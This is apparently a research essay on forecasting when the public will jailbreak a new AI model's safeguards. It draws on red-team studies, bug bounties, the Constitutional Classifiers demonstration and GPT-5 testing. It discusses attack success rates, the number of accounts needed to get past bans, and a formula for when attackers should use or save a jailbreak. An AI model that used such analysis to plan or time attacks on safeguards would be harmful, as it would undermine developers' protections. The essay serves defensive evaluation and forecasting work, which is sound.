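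Successful adaptive attacks usually worked within the first two rounds of rewriting. Franco concludes that further rounds gain the attacker little, but the tree search stopped after three rounds, so the study provides little evidence about persistent attackers. The early successes matter more for a launch-day forecast because they suggest that a simple program can quickly find a first harmful answer.

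Averaging also hides large differences between subjects. The tree search succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 but 0.4% of those to Fable 5, and only five of Fable 5's 702 confirmed successes were in cybersecurity. A forecast of a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5 based on the overall 6.1% success rate would have been much too early.

A bug stopped the iterative-rewriting test of Fable 5 after 27 of the 55 subcategories. The study does not model production filters and monitoring, which Franco expects would lower the success rates. It also does not explain how it ruled out replies from Fable 5's fallback model, Opus 4.8. The three judges can make mistakes in either direction.

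*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) was publicly listed on 16 June, four days after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Unless Franco had early access, he made more than 66,000 attempts on the model in about three days, or over 20,000 a day from one laboratory. He would also have had hundreds of harmful answers from Fable 5 several days before publishing any results.

### Old jailbreaks and copied prompts

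A forecast based only on newly generated test queries leaves out old jailbreaks that still work, such as the eleven that Hall reports for Fable 5, so the predicted date will be too late. This error may be shrinking, since fewer of 0DIN's old jailbreaks have worked on each new Anthropic model.

By contrast, duplicate attempts, which were common in the agent contest, lengthen the forecast time. If only one in 50 of the million daily attempts were new, the forecast in the worked example would increase from three hours to more than six days.

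There is little data on how much people copy each other's prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of how jailbreak attempts change, simulates inexperienced users by having them choose prompts in proportion to their popularity on a jailbreak-sharing site. This is plausible, but the study did not measure whether real users do it. Copies still add some chance of success, because a prompt that fails once may work on the next try. People also tend to copy prompts that worked on an earlier model, so a copied prompt may have a better chance than a new one.

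### Bans, updated classifiers and secrecy

Converting queries into hours assumes that attackers can keep sending queries. Developers limit how many messages an account can send and ban accounts that repeatedly trigger the safeguards. In one test of GPT-5 before its release, the safeguards blocked the testers every four messages on average. A forecast that leaves out these interruptions will be too early, especially for breaks that need many attempts.

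The UK institute ran its attack on accounts exempt from bans. Davies and colleagues write that on ordinary accounts the repeated flags would probably have led to a ban. If the safeguards flagged half of 800,000 queries and the developer banned each account after 100 flags, the attacker would need 4,000 accounts. But bans hardly delay someone who needs only 20 messages to get a screenshot, so they widen the gap between the first minor break and the first serious one.

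Classifiers can also change after launch. *JailbreaksOverTime* used timestamped conversations from ten months of real use and found that a detector trained on earlier data did poorly against newer jailbreaks. Universal jailbreaks changed slowly enough that retraining the detector every week on its own labels worked well. If a developer retrains its classifier this way, a forecast that assumes fixed safeguards will be too early for breaks that take weeks to develop, but forecasts of breaks on the first afternoon won't be affected.

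An update can also weaken the safeguards. If Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's safety margin because users complained about unnecessary refusals, the public could break the safeguards earlier than a forecast made before the change had predicted.

Even a perfect forecast of the first successful attack would give too early a date for the first public one, because people delay publishing what they find or withhold it. Developers encourage some of this secrecy for good reason. For example, when Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it opened a programme on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks for Anthropic to review.

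Criminals may have a reason to wait as well. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post, compares the risk that a jailbreak stops working with the benefit of saving it for a more capable model. The post assumes that the chance of a jailbreak still working halves every h months and that its value grows by one unit each time AI capability doubles, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then:

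U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

If the result is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. The post sets τ to 4.3 months, based on the evaluation group METR's estimates of how quickly AI systems are learning to complete longer tasks. Waiting is then better only if the half-life h is more than about three months. If h is a year, the attacker should wait 13 months.

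0DIN's counts suggest a much shorter half-life for jailbreaks that defenders already know. Opus 4.8 came out after Opus 4.6, so it preceded Fable 5 by at most four months. If about 12% of the jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8 still worked on Fable 5, as estimated earlier, their half-life was at most about six weeks. With a half-life that short, this model of waiting implies that nobody should wait. Secret jailbreaks may last longer, because developers have not seen them. The model of waiting also leaves out people who want attention and gain most by posting first.

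### Three systems: the tests and the outcomes

Early evidence can be compared with the outcome for GPT-5, Fable 5 and Anthropic's demonstration of its Constitutional Classifiers. Nobody made a formal forecast for any of them, so the forecasts below are reconstructions.

#### GPT-5

Participants in a Gray Swan test made 28,367 attempts to get GPT-5 to answer questions about biological weapons, and 277 (0.98%) produced high-quality jailbreak reports. At that rate, the first success would take about 100 attempts, which the public could make within minutes of a launch. Several groups claimed breaks within a day, and Pliny posted a day after the launch that jailbroken copies of GPT-5 were writing malware for him. The forecast would have correctly predicted a break within the first day, but so would one based only on earlier launches. The test also covered a different subject from the public breaks.

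Other tests suggested that a serious break would take longer. Nineteen testers with doctorates in biology filed 46 reports after about 380 hours, and only three contained information that OpenAI considered practically useful for developing a weapon. OpenAI said the monitor that checks the model's output would have blocked those three. It also reviewed 60 examples from the Gray Swan test and found that the monitor would have blocked 58. The other two had been wrongly graded as jailbreaks.

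This result is less reassuring when converted into time. If the 60 examples were typical, the rule of thumb for zero successes puts the share getting past the monitor below 5%. Multiplying that by the 0.98% gives at most one complete break in about 2,000 attempts. At a million attempts a day, the result would still be compatible with a serious break within three minutes. The record contains no confirmed serious break of GPT-5 in its first week, but these 60 examples could not have predicted that. The UK institute found one jailbreak that got past every layer, and OpenAI was patching it when it published its account.

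#### Claude Fable 5

The outside partner tried 30 publicly known techniques before the launch, and none worked. A forecaster who relied on that result would have expected known techniques to fail on launch day, but 0DIN reported otherwise. The two results may not conflict, because 0DIN used different techniques and probably different requests. Still, a test with no successes gives false reassurance if the list of attacks is short.

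The bounty before release produced no universal jailbreak, and there has been no well-sourced report of one since the launch. This agreement between the pre-release evidence and the outcome so far is weak support for any forecasting method, because the public had so little time with the original safeguards and people may have kept a universal jailbreak secret.

#### The Constitutional Classifiers demonstration

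In Anthropic's automated test before the demonstration, 4.4% of computer-generated jailbreak prompts got past the updated system. A forecaster could derive two very different predictions from this figure. If each attempt at each of the eight questions had an independent 4.4% chance of success, one person answering them in order would need about 180 attempts. The participants together made that many chats about every six minutes. If one prompt had to work on all eight questions, with an independent 4.4% chance on each, its probability of success would be 0.044⁸, or about one in 70 billion. At 43,000 chats a day, finding such a prompt would take about 4,500 years.

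The first full pass came after a little over five days, and one participant found a universal jailbreak by the end of the week. The short forecast fails because the generated prompts poorly reflected how hard the questions were and how detailed the grader required the answers to be. The long forecast fails because a technique that works on one dangerous question is much more likely to work on the next, and because people improve their techniques.

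Forecasts based on hours of human testing did better. The earlier bounty gave an upper limit of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, or 3.7 in the demonstration's 3,700 hours. Participants found one, so the prediction was correct, but it would have been correct for any number from zero to three.

### Could a forecast beat "within a day"?

Query-based forecasts probably don't predict the public date of minor breaks. Once a model has millions of users, getting one harmful answer takes so few attempts that a query-based forecast will give nearly every launch a close to 100% chance of a break on the first day. Only half of the ten usable launches in the dated record have a reported break that early.

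The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the break happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. On those ten launches, always forecasting 99% would give an average score of 0.49, while always forecasting 50% would give 0.25. Some of the quiet launches may have had breaks that nobody reported, which would improve the score of the 99% forecast. If we drop the three launches that nobody watched closely, the query-based forecast of 99% still scores worse, at 0.28 compared with 0.20 for a constant forecast at the new base rate of 71%.

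The launches that lasted longer may also have differed mainly in r, since OpenAI had most of the first-day breaks and probably attracts the most attackers. A forecaster trying to improve on "within a day" for minor breaks might therefore learn more from estimating how many people are likely to attack the model than from running another thousand test queries.

A query-based forecast adds more for a narrow jailbreak that strangers can reproduce, at about CJS-1 or CJS-2. In the worked example, a prompt that works one time in ten takes 6.6 days to find at a million attempts a day, so it isn't obvious in advance whether the break would come on launch day or never. The record has no base rate for such breaks. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of how often queries pass a fixed threshold were wrong by a factor of six on average. An error of that size would put the break anywhere between about one day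 and 40 days after launch. A response team could use that range, though adaptation, bans and an unknown r would widen it.

Random attempts are a poor model of how people find universal jailbreaks. The time skilled testers need and the number of queries an adaptive program uses are more relevant. A forecast based on static attacks could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

A developer who doesn't know r can still use query-based forecasts to compare versions of a classifier. If one version takes ten times as many attempts to break as another, the expected wait is also ten times as long, provided that both would face the same attackers. This helps the developer choose which version to release, even if neither forecast gives a reliable date.

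### A fair test

In a fair test, before launch, each forecaster would give a third party sealed probabilities that the public will break the model's safeguards within 24 hours, seven days and 90 days. Sealing is needed because a public forecast that a model will last for months would invite attackers to prove it wrong. The forecasts also have to apply to the version that the public receives, so if the developer changes the safeguards after the last test, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, the forecasters need a chance to test again.

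The organisers would fix the severity threshold in advance, including the version of the scale and the tools that serve as the baseline. They could ask the cybersecurity question from the first section, along with a weaker question about any demonstrated break. They would include every major launch and pay someone to watch each one for the full 90 days. A lack of reported breaks would then be evidence that no public break had occurred, unlike in the existing record.

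The developer would log how many attack attempts arrive each hour, how many are near-copies of others, how many accounts it bans and when it changes a classifier. With these logs, anyone checking a forecast could tell an error about the model's resistance from an error about the rate of attempts. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the break will take 130,000 attempts over three hours, and it takes 130,000 attempts in ten minutes. The forecaster was right about the resistance and wrong only about the rate, but without the logs the whole forecast would look wrong. Developers may not want to publish such figures, but an independent auditor could hold them.

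The scoring rule should be proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The Brier score is proper, and the organisers could average it over the three deadlines. They would need a separate rule for models that developers withdraw. Survival methods usually assume that cases leave the sample for reasons unrelated to the event, but Fable 5 went offline because of a reported bypass. Treating it as an ordinary censored observation would hide a sign that its safeguards were weak. Forecasters could instead give a separate probability that a jailbreak report will lead to a withdrawal.

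The query-based forecasts would be compared with each developer's base rate and the prediction-market price at release. It would take time to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose the public breaks the safeguards of half of all new models within the deadline, and a well-calibrated method gives each launch either an 80% or a 20% chance. It would take about 28 independent launches for the method's advantage over a constant 50% forecast to reach twice the standard error. A well-calibrated method that gives only 70% or 30% would need about 84. At roughly ten major launches a year, 28 launches would take about three years.

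Contest data could give an earlier answer. A researcher with the full log of the agent contest could use the first day's failed attempts on each combination of model and forbidden behaviour to predict when its first break would come, then compare the prediction with the recorded time. Success would not prove that the method works for launches, because the combinations are not independent and a contest has no bans or secrecy. But a method that failed in the contest would be unlikely to do better at a launch, where the forecaster also has to guess the number of attempts.
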